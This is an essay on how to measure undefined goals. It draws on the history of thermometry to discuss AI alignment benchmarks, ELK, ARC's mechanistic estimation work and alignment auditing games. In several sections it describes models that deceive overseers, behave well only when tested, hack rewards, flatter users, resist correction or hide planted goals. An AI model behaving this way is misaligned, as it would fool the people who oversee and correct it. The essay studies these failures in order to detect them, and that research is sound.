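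People first judged temperature by their sense of hot and cold. They then built thermoscopes, tubes of fluid that showed which of two things was hotter but gave no numbers. These instruments could correct the sense they were based on. After one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water feels cool to the first and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks a new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but may overrule it in particular cases.

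To put numbers on a scale, instrument makers needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried melting butter, the hottest day of summer and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Boiling water looked better, but when the Royal Society set up a committee in 1776, the boiling points marked on even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. José Luis Granados Mateo describes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* how the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the air from its water. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Experimenters found that the steam above boiling water at standard pressure was a steadier reference. They were also lucky, because steam condenses at a regular temperature only if the air contains dust, and ordinary air nearly always does.

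Thermometers that matched at freezing and boiling still differed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26. De Luc tried to determine which thermometer was right by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. Mercury came closest, reading 38.6 where he calculated 40. But he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and the chemist John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

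In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When his air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Regnault assumed little more than that a thing has only one temperature at a time. He hadn't shown that air thermometers were right, but he had good reason to stop using mercury at high temperatures.

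William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then worked out a concept of temperature that didn't depend on any particular thermometer, and experiments with gases connected it to real instruments. Chang calls the whole process *epistemic iteration*, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

Regnault had no ground truth, as in the argument's second step, but he could still find errors. Agreement between imperfect instruments partly made up for the lack of one. When the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, his critics proposed several other methods. Chang, as quoted by NYU, judged that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was "their agreement with each other".

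Regnault's test could also have been inconclusive. Several types of thermometer might each have been consistent but given different readings from one another, or every type might have failed. He also had to judge when he had checked enough, since he could always have found something else to vary.

### What alignment researchers can copy

Regnault's test is the easiest step to copy. Researchers can reword the questions in an honesty test, or change who grades the answers, and see whether models' scores stay roughly the same. If the scores change a lot, the test is unreliable, and researchers can learn this without defining honesty.

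Researchers can also start from rough judgements, as the makers of thermoscopes did. A new test should give a bad score to a model that lies in ways everyone recognizes. If it does, they have some reason to take the test seriously when its score contradicts their impression of a less obvious case.

Reference points are harder to find when the goal is undefined. Researchers can deliberately train a flaw into a model and use it as a reference, but it may not resemble the flaws that ordinary training produces.

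It is also unclear whether alignment is one quantity. A staff member at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, discusses this problem for AI capability in *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*. One model may be better at programming in Python and another at translating Latin, so which is more capable overall depends on which tasks people care about. Likewise, a model could be truthful about medicine and still flatter users about their poems. An honesty test on medicine and another on poems may then give different scores without either being faulty. Regnault could infer a fault from disagreement because he assumed that each thing had a single temperature.

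As the post *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?* argues, a good measurement depends on a pattern that others can reproduce. With temperature, a single number for each object predicts which of two objects will warm up when they touch. A reply to the post objects that people can measure temperature coherently because they understand the laws behind it, but people built useful thermometers before they understood those laws. People could trust a number for alignment in a similar way if it predicted what models do in situations unlike the test.

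The most important difference is optimization pressure. The boiling point of water did not change when the Royal Society studied it, but a developer can train a model until it does well on a set of tests. If the tests have similar questions, the scores may all rise while the model's behaviour elsewhere stays the same. The METR staff member's post warns that instruments can agree even though they track different properties, if those properties happen to occur together in the cases people have observed. Agreement is stronger evidence when the instruments differ in design and agree across a wide range of situations. For AI, it also matters that at least some of the tests are ones the model has not been trained to pass.

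### Two checks on what a test measures

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem because they measure things they can't see, such as intelligence and anxiety. A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Donald Campbell, who later formulated Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske described two standard checks in 1959. A test should agree with other tests of the same concept, especially those that use different methods, and it should be reasonably independent of tests of other concepts.

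Researchers need to check both whether tests of the same trait agree with each other and whether they also agree with tests of other traits. Suppose three tests of honesty in language models rank the models in nearly the same order, but a vocabulary test ranks them in that order too. The agreement among the honesty tests is then weak evidence that they measure honesty, because all three may be measuring how well a model understands the questions.

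*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) recommends combining several methods and refining both the tests and the concepts over time. It gives the example of European car safety regulators, who broadened the idea of a crashworthy car to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. A measure can therefore help people work out what they want, as long as they remain willing to change the measure.

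### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether scores on common safety benchmarks were independent of general capability. They worried about what they called safetywashing, in which a company could train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise, and present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

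They compared 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They calculated a single capability score for each model from twelve benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They weighted the benchmarks so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as one number could, which was 70.8% for the chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

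Ren and colleagues found that two alignment benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The figures were almost the same when the researchers replaced the capability score with the computing power used in training. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench tracked general capability more closely than one capability benchmark typically tracks another, and Chatbot Arena tracked it slightly less closely.

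Ren and colleagues conclude that these alignment benchmarks largely measure capability. But both benchmarks give higher scores to answers that people like, and people like competent answers. Someone who defines alignment as satisfying human preferences could reply that capability is part of alignment, while someone who defines it as a model never working against its users could reply that neither benchmark measures alignment at all. The correlations can't show which reply is right, because the two replies depend on different definitions of alignment.

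A correlation across models can also have other causes. Developers with more money may spend more on both computing power and safety training, so the two kinds of score could rise together even if they measured different things. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that gave random scores would be independent of capability too. If researchers kept only benchmarks with low correlations, they might also discard measures of real safety properties that improve with capability.

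The study's results suggest that developers could raise alignment scores just by building larger models, though they don't show that any developer did so to look safe. The scores could rise even when nobody was trying to raise them, so a proxy can mislead a field without much effort directed at it. How much effort shifts toward the proxy in other cases depends on how strongly funders, employers and journals reward the score.

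Later reviews found more basic weaknesses. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI measurement as a young field without the formal foundations that measurement has in physics or psychology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks use a proxy of a proxy. Designers turn an abstract idea such as harmlessness into a set of prompts, then turn the model's answers into a number, and meaning can be lost at each stage. The paper adds that many harms exist only in relation to competing values, so more careful testing alone wouldn't settle what to count.

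*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. It cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. It also cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This makes Regnault's kind of check difficult. He could see that a gap of 6.5 degrees was much more serious than one of 0.3, but researchers who don't know how much a score varies by chance can't tell whether two tests really disagree.

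Ulurmak and Kurban still regard benchmark scores as useful evidence, and saturation doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. The reviews show that researchers often skip checks they could make. Many errors may therefore go unnoticed because nobody checked for them, and better practice could fix that even if the goal stays undefined.

### Can anyone see the breaking point coming?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the stronger claim that developers can't avoid a gap between what they intend and what a general-purpose AI system does, and can't know in advance how much optimization will make the gap dangerous.

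Part of the gap would remain even if developers could state their objective perfectly, because a model can't represent every possible function, learns from limited data, and stops training before it finds the best possible fit. Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that learned to associate insects with leaves and could fail when an insect appeared against another background. They treat each of the three sources of error as zero or greater. However, the error from incomplete training can be negative, since a model whose training stops early can do better on new data than one that fits the training data as closely as possible. Their conclusion still holds, because the total error can't be negative and is very unlikely to be exactly zero.

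The rest of the gap between the proxy and the goal arises because training needs an objective written as an explicit mathematical function, while human preferences are vague and depend on context. People disagree about what truthfulness requires, and even one person's choices rarely fit a consistent scale of value. Maier and colleagues conclude that the proxy will always differ from the goal.

This much is convincing, but a difference can be small and harmless. To show that it is dangerous, they rely on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results and related work, in which the outcome depends on whether very large errors are rarer than very large true values. They argue that a complex goal lets the error grow in many directions, so harm from continued optimization is a "plausible default". They acknowledge that the mathematics covers only specific families of distributions. The number of directions also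 doesn't show how often large errors occur, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined were consistent with light tails.

It is also unclear what a heavy or light tail in the error would mean if people have no consistent scale of value, as Maier and colleagues say is usual, because there is then no true value to subtract from the proxy. A more modest version of the argument could avoid this problem by relying on Neth's condition for harm, which requires only a ranking of outcomes.

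People may notice when they have passed the turning point even if nobody can predict it. Developers can pause training, give the model unfamiliar tasks and ask people to examine what it does. Gao and colleagues could see the turning point in their experiment because they kept one reward model out of the optimization, though that model was only a stand-in for human judges.

Maier and colleagues reply that they expect highly capable agents will tend to resist correction, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any objective. Developers might then notice the problem only when they could no longer fix it. Maier and colleagues take this claim about agents' behavior as a condition of their argument, but other writers dispute it, and it doesn't follow from the difficulty of defining the goal.

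The proposed remedy is to limit optimization, either by stopping training early to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent. But if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can show that a particular limit stops optimization before that point, or say how wide the margin is. The argument gives developers a reason to optimize less where a mistake would be irreversible. Where they can undo a mistake, they can continue in small steps if they keep some checks out of training and are willing to stop when results on those checks get worse.

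## Replacing a vague problem with a precise one nearby

Limiting optimization leaves the faulty proxy in place. Some researchers hope instead to find definitions that hold up however hard anyone optimizes for them. Maier and colleagues expect every proxy for human preferences to differ from the goal, but in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth thinks it basically wrong to say that every measure is an imperfect proxy. He calls the exceptions *True Names*, meaning mathematical formulations of a concept that keep working as intended under heavy optimization.

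His example is a secure electronic device that might leak information by radio. Its designers ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal signal. An eavesdropper can still learn something, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is its square. The correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that the internal signal is 0, and one who receives a 1 knows that it is either −1 or 1.

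The designers should have required zero *mutual information*, which measures how much one signal reveals about another through any kind of relationship. For an internal signal *X* and a leaked signal *Y*, it is the average of

log₂ [ P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*)) ]

over all pairs of values, weighted by how often each pair occurs. In the example it comes to about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits that the internal signal contains. It is zero only if the two signals are statistically independent, and then no calculation on the leaked signal can improve the eavesdropper's guess.

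People trust an ordinary proxy because it has tracked the goal among the options they have tried. Zero mutual information, by contrast, comes with a proof that covers every calculation an eavesdropper could make, including those nobody has thought of. A definition passes Wentworth's test for a True Name if researchers can show, by both mathematics and experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

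But the proof covers only the radio signal. The device could still leak through its power supply, or an employee could sell its secrets. Engineers also can't reduce leakage to exactly zero, and commenters on *Why Agent Foundations?* disputed how far the example carries over to systems that must tolerate errors such as hardware failures. A leak of a thousandth of a bit per second can add up to 86 bits in a day, a large part of a 128-bit encryption key. The definition still helps here, because engineers can use it to put an upper limit on how much an eavesdropper could learn.

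Wentworth accepts that people sometimes solve a problem without a True Name. For example, competition and reputation gave builders usable nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. He thinks relying on such luck with AI would be dangerous, since a failure may look fine at first. For alignment, he would like a True Name for human values, "insofar as such a thing exists", or for a possible substitute, such as an AI system's willingness to accept correction. Nobody has one yet, so he and others work on more basic concepts, such as optimization, goals and abstraction. *Agent foundations*, an essay on this kind of research, points out that a theorem can be valid even if its axioms match nothing in reality. A theorem about goals will help developers only if real AI systems have goals in the theorem's sense.

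### Getting a model to report what it knows

Researchers without a True Name can work on a *nearby proxy*, a precise problem or measure chosen because it seems close to the ill-defined goal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, says its mission is to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. Since 2021 it has chosen several such proxies, each more precise than the last.

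*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the first of these problems with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system that operates the vault's machinery predicts what the security camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video people rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief and another might replace the diamond with a convincing fake, but the video would appear to show the diamond in both cases.

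To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow represent the swap. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a model to report such information. Christiano and colleagues imagine training an additional part of the model, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, and at least two very different reporters would give all of those answers correctly:

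- The *direct translator* works out what the model's internal representation implies and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Training can't distinguish an honest model from a human simulator, which gives the answer people would believe, because the two differ only where people would be fooled. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, since it reproduces them. Asking the model whether it is honest doesn't help. In an example from *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, the model says yes because that is the answer its questioner is most likely to believe.

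This is a much smaller problem than alignment. Christiano and colleagues narrow it further by considering only clearly wrong answers to straightforward questions about the world. They argue that solving this version may be enough to deploy AI safely.

### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC studied the problem through a game between two roles. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it has the information to answer correctly.

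The human simulator defeats the obvious proposal, which is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope it generalizes. The builder then suggests that one person operate the vault and try to fool an observer, and that the operator supply the answers used for training. If the operator exploits a weakness in the camera's software that the observer didn't think of, the observer will answer wrongly, so a reporter that imitates the observer no longer fits the data. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an observer thorough enough to check every such weakness. This reporter fits the data, but it will miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows.

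Next, the builder proposes that AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that a neural network might learn some facts from data with far less computation than it would take to discover and explain them, so the assistants could need much more computing power than the vault's own AI. Finally, the builder suggests searching directly for the picture of the world that best lets people predict the videos. The breaker replies that this picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people could predict every pixel and still not know how to answer the question.

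One clear failure is enough to reject a proposal, so this method allows progress even if nobody can say in general what an honest reporter is. Researchers can also reject a bad counterexample. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a failure story in which an AI simulates the world atom by atom. Christiano found that the story contradicted itself, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a less detailed simulation raised the same difficulty, so he kept the objection.

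The method is weaker at showing that a proposal works, because a proposal may survive only because nobody was inventive enough to break it. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a counterexample, rather than a proof of safety. A great deal of practical testing would follow. He put the chance of finding a strategy that survives at 25–50%, and thought that researchers who failed would probably find some simple situations in which misalignment seems unavoidable. He also called the problem statement "incredibly imprecise", since researchers have to judge which failure stories are plausible.

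Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either make significant progress towards a solution or clearly understand why the problem was hard. ARC offered a prize for proposals, and EleutherAI, another research group, later worked on the problem too. ARC still had no complete solution in 2026.

### Estimating behaviour without samples

ARC's next idea was to look for unusual causes. During training, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a later video shows one because of a fake, a different process inside the model should produce its prediction, and a detector might pick up the difference. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu of ARC about the hope of first formalizing the rough reasoning that mathematicians use when they have no proof, then using it to define such anomalies mathematically.

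ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) announced the more concrete aim of predicting a neural network's average output from its internal structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would. This matters most for rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling alone would need about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

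Mike Winer (2026) gives his own view of the full plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would monitor a network during training, record the structure it acquires, and use that record to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic. They would then train the network to lower the estimate, possibly without ever having seen the network cause a catastrophe.

The baseline is to run a network on *N* random inputs and average the outputs, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. The *Matching Sampling Principle* is ARC's conjecture that a "mechanistic" method can always do at least as well in similar time. For every type of network there should be an estimating procedure, and for every setting of the network's weights an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights. Given the explanation, the procedure must,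 for every *N*, have a squared error no greater than variance / *N* and take no longer than a fixed multiple of the time for *N* runs.

ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole. The explanation could state the network's average output and the procedure could copy it, which would satisfy the criterion perfectly without explaining anything. ARC closed the loophole by dividing each input into a random context and a remainder. The procedure now has to estimate the average output for the given context, and its accuracy is averaged over contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for a vast number of contexts. ARC could recognize the flaw in the first version because its researchers already had some idea of what an explanation should do.

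### The prime-factor example

Winer illustrates the mechanistic approach by asking what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 has two prime factors, so it qualifies, while 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it doesn't. If each number scores +1 when its count of prime factors is even and −1 when the count is odd, and *S* is the average score, the fraction is (1 + *S*)/2.

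Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 515 even and 485 odd, so the scores add up to 30. Someone who relies on sampling divides 30 by 1,000 to get *S* = 0.03 and concludes that 51.5% of all the numbers are even. This assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's, so its first estimate of *S* is zero. Checking 1,000 numbers replaces 1,000 guesses with known scores and leaves the rest at zero. The new estimate of *S* is 30 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000003, and the fraction stays almost exactly at 50%. This answer is much the closer of the two, because mathematicians have proved that the two scores become equally common as the range grows, although they have not proved that the scores are independent.

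The same caution can give badly wrong answers. In an example from ARC, a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, but the explanation doesn't account for this. With inputs of *n* bits, the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero for long inputs, while sampling gives 1. If the network always outputs 1, sampling is right. ARC replies that a short explanation must then exist, and that the procedure would also answer 1 if it had that explanation. The general idea, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, is that behaviour too surprising to be chance has a structural reason.

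ARC accepts this risk because a network might be deceptive, behaving well whenever it is tested and differently elsewhere. A hundred good outputs are therefore weak evidence about its other outputs unless someone knows why they were good.

The approach has worked in simple cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, basic neural networks in which each layer feeds the next. The method carries summary statistics, such as averages, variances and correlations, from layer to layer. For wide networks with random weights, it is more accurate than sampling. With about as much computation as running the network *N* times, it sometimes came within 30% of probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N*.

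Random networks, though, contain no learned structure to explain. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. A reply on ARC's behalf under an August 2026 post says its researchers can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

### What ARC can't define

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although the word is part of its central conjecture. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole network or any part of it, but he warns that his essay doesn't fully convey the concept. ARC thinks its researchers' opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide their work. Like the hiring committee that can't define a good scientist, they can therefore agree on clear cases. But if someone found a method that matched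 sampling in an unfamiliar way, they might disagree about whether it confirmed the conjecture.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is in a worse state. Winer says nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and he can't begin to explain how it would work. ARC has mostly put it aside. Winer thinks that if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide other aims, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

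The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, as better or worse. Winer says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a system to. He favours an AI that helps users according to their present preferences and leaves hard questions to their later judgement. Such a system would have to make the world better, as the user would eventually judge it, without manipulating the user into approving. This is the same difficulty as in the SmartVault problem, where a faked diamond also earns approval. ARC has postponed its original question by moving to more precise problems.

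### Which steps have arguments behind them

Even a complete proof of the Matching Sampling Principle would not produce an aligned system. ARC would also need several other things to be true:

1. **Explanations can be found cheaply.** The principle says only that they exist. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, thinks it very likely that they do, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood nearly every surprising result of a computation. He gives less than even odds that finding an explanation costs little more than training the network.
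2. **The method works on real inputs.** Researchers have to learn from samples what people ask an AI system. Winer argues that this is safe because training may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data that way, unless somebody has deliberately poisoned it.
3. **Something can recognize a catastrophe.** *Competing with sampling* suggests a detector built from language models. It concedes that a smarter model could fool the detector, and mostly leaves that problem for another time.
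4. **The estimate stays accurate when developers train against it.** Winer says that the estimator must be robust to this, but ARC has not shown that it would be.

The arguments for the first two are inconclusive, and the third is largely an assumption. A reply on ARC's behalf in the comments on *Returning to ARC* suggests estimating how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model can do so in a way that no investigation would discover.

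A Goodhart effect would appear at the fourth condition. ARC's principle is meant to hold for any weights, even the worst possible ones, which is a far stronger guarantee than an ordinary proxy comes with. But in one version, the procedure for finding explanations is chosen to suit the procedure that trains the network. If training also uses the resulting estimates, each procedure depends on the other, and the principle as stated leaves open whether a suitable pair exists.

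Squared error can also be a poor guide to what ARC wants. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a lock that opens on a single combination. Someone who guesses that the chance of opening it is zero has a tiny squared error but has learned nothing about the lock. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, and a researcher can draw only a million samples. The expected squared error of sampling is about 10⁻¹⁵, a thousand times the 10⁻¹⁸ from guessing zero. Sampling would have the smaller error with more than a billion samples, and the principle covers every sample size, so guessing zero doesn't satisfy the principle as a whole. But a researcher who tested a method only at a feasible sample size could mistake the empty guess for success. A measure of relative error, like the 30% figure for random networks, avoids this mistake.

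### Choosing problems because they are tractable

A sceptic could say that ARC has moved towards problems it can solve and away from the one that matters. Winer notes that estimation problems are easy to divide among academics, who can each take a type of network they know well. The question of what to align a system to cannot be divided this way, and it gets little attention. Random networks are tractable partly because they contain no learned structure, but any deception would be learned. Christiano observed in 2021 that academics typically choose problems by tractability. If a whole field does so, its record of solved problems will overstate its progress on the goal.

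A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objects that whether a system acted as someone intended depends on what the person meant, what they had misunderstood and who else was affected, among other things. None of this is in the network's weights. The commenter thinks formal work begins by replacing these questions with a reward function or a catastrophe detector, and so removes the parts people care about most. But the commenter grants that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system opened data it was supposed to leave alone.

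A precise problem can clarify a vague question even when it fails to capture that question. Christiano's example is cryptography, whose early researchers told informal stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. ARC's own work has produced smaller clarifications. Before 2021, a researcher might have said that a model should answer honestly. The human simulator shows that a model can give the right answer to every question people can check and still fail to answer honestly. The loophole in the first Matching Sampling Principle showed that an explanation must help with many questions rather than one.

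The comparison with cryptography has a limit. When someone reads a message that was supposed to be secret, everyone can see that the system failed, and the designers can revise their definition. ARC can test its estimates against very large samples, but it has no similar test of whether a better estimate brings it closer to alignment.

Precision makes it easier to find out that an approach has failed. ARC says it previously had no benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. Success would still leave the original question open. According to another reply on ARC's behalf, the group will first explain computations, whose meaning is exact, and then things people can observe.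 Only after that would it try to specify hidden facts, such as whether a diamond is really there, and its ideas for doing so are "far from a complete story".

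## Should alignment research have a progress metric?

ARC chose its own precise problems, and other researchers can ignore them. A *progress metric*, a number that a research field uses to judge whether work advances the field, influences many more people. Sam Marks of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed one for part of alignment research in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, disagreed strongly in the comments.

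Marks compares alignment with parts of machine learning whose researchers agree on what they are trying to do. Those who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and those who develop reinforcement-learning algorithms try to raise the average reward in standard test environments. Marks admits that somebody could game these proxies, for example by building assumptions about the test environments into an algorithm, but he thinks this matters little in practice.

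An alignment researcher can't describe her job so easily. Marks imagines one telling a listener that she wants AI systems to behave as their developers intend, and giving reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples of failure. The listener concludes that alignment research means fixing those two faults, but she replies that they are test cases for a general solution. A fix for reward hacking that didn't affect sycophancy might or might not be progress, depending on how it worked.

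Marks thinks this vagueness causes several problems. The field is hard to grow, because newcomers don't know what to work on. Nobody can tell which lines of research deserve more investment, so people argue about it. The field follows a few prominent people, who disagree with one another and may be wrong. A researcher learns little about whether her project is going well until she publishes it and sees how colleagues react.

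His proposal concerns *alignment auditing*, which means investigating an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour. Researchers would build tools for an AI agent that does the auditing. They would judge each tool by how much more often the agent finds a known flaw when it has the tool.

### How an auditing game works

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model can't tell whether the model is sound or she has missed something. An auditing game provides a ground truth, because somebody has planted the flaw:

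1. One team trains a flaw into a model, and usually also trains the model not to admit it. The result is a *model organism*, an AI model with a known flaw on which people can test methods for finding flaws.
2. Auditors who don't know the flaw receive the model and a set of tools.
3. They investigate within a fixed budget and then say what they think the flaw is.
4. A judge compares their answer with the planted flaw.
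5. The organizers repeat the game many times with and without a particular tool, and take the difference in success rates as the tool's value.

Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and there are too few experts to recruit new ones each time. An AI agent can start from the same state as often as the organizers like.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reported the experiment behind the proposal. An investigator agent was given a model organism that human teams had already audited, whose hidden goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use *interpretability* tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It found the goal in 13% of runs. Because the agent tended to stick to its early hypotheses, the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined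 their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

The researchers tested two more agents on other tasks. One wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held hundreds of conversations at once and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

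When the researchers varied the investigator's tools, they found that interpretability and a semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning, mattered most for winning. Marks thought this might be the strongest evidence yet of progress towards making interpretability useful for alignment. But the game was unusually well suited to semantic search because, as Marks notes, the training data included documents that more or less explained the model's secret. An auditor who found one would understand most of the answer. A developer's ordinary training data is unlikely to contain a description of a flaw that nobody knows about. The researchers also used the same game both to improve the investigator and to test it, so its success rate may not carry over to other models.

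Marks expected the metric to make research more concrete. Researchers who study the differences between two versions of a model usually check whether their findings look real. They could instead test whether their tool helps an agent discover that a model trained to write insecure code has become broadly misaligned. Other researchers disturb a model's internal signals to make it reveal what it is hiding, and each group has invented its own test. A shared auditing game would let them compare their methods.

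He said that success in auditing games had "the right shape to be a progress metric", but that the field first needed many more good model organisms.

### Ngo's objections and Marks's replies

Ngo called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that the greatest advances, which Kuhn called revolutionary, bring new concepts that nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. He also thinks alignment is a serious problem because machine learning researchers pursue higher numbers and don't try to explain how artificial minds work. Alignment researchers should supply that explanation, and imitating the rest of the field would lead them away from it.

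Marks replied that someone who claims to have an insight can show it is real by solving a problem nobody else can. Atomic physicists did this in 1945, when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He accepted that researchers may not know which problem an insight will solve until they have it, and that a problem chosen in advance may stop mattering when the field's concepts change. But he thought these were objections to steering research by any concrete problem, whether or not it has a numerical metric.

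Ngo answered that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to say beforehand what it should solve. Predicting which biological puzzles the theory of evolution would explain was about as hard as coming up with the theory. He thinks that if physicists after Galileo had organized their field around a metric, they would have lost most of their later progress, because they couldn't have known which numbers mattered.

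The bomb example supports Ngo's view at least as much as Marks's. The physicists could choose that demonstration because they already had the theory, whereas a progress metric has to guide people who don't yet have a theory. An auditing game, however, doesn't depend on any one theory of how models work, so a tool based on entirely new concepts can raise the success rate even if the judge doesn't understand it. But the choice of flaws does depend on current ideas. A team can plant sycophancy because people already have that concept, but it can't deliberately plant a flaw that nobody can describe. A theory that revealed such a flaw would earn no credit in the existing games.

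Ngo also thinks bad metrics are worse than none, because they lead people astray. He wants junior researchers to feel that their job is to understand misalignment better than anyone else. If they optimize a proxy someone else designed, he expects it to be a bad one "by the nature of the problem".

Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and said the same of badly chosen concrete problems. He said he sometimes sends irritable messages to researchers who he thinks are pulling the field in the wrong direction. He had proposed one specific kind of metric and wanted to hear what was wrong with it. He was not asking people to introduce metrics in general, which he expected to go badly.

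This was a fair request, since Ngo had not discussed auditing games. But Ngo's general argument still has some force. If most proxies for an undefined goal are bad, a new one probably is too, unless someone gives good reasons to believe it is better. Marks did give reasons, but he also appealed to his own position at the forefront of the field, while apologising for sounding haughty. This appeal was awkward because the metric was meant to reduce deference to a few leading figures.

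Finally, Ngo thought that most of the drawbacks Marks had listed were signs of a healthy field. In his view, new researchers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and making them more confident would make their research worse. It is also right to be unsure which lines of research will succeed. A fast-moving field is hard to join because outsiders don't share its concepts, and it would have been absurd to tell Einstein to replace his thought experiments with something easier to recruit for. Researchers also don't have to wait for their colleagues' reactions, since they can learn a great deal from experiments and the best researchers can judge their own work.

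Marks replied that these conditions may be normal and even healthy in a young field, but that this doesn't mean changing them would be harmful. An advance that made it easier to tell correctly which research was making progress would be good.

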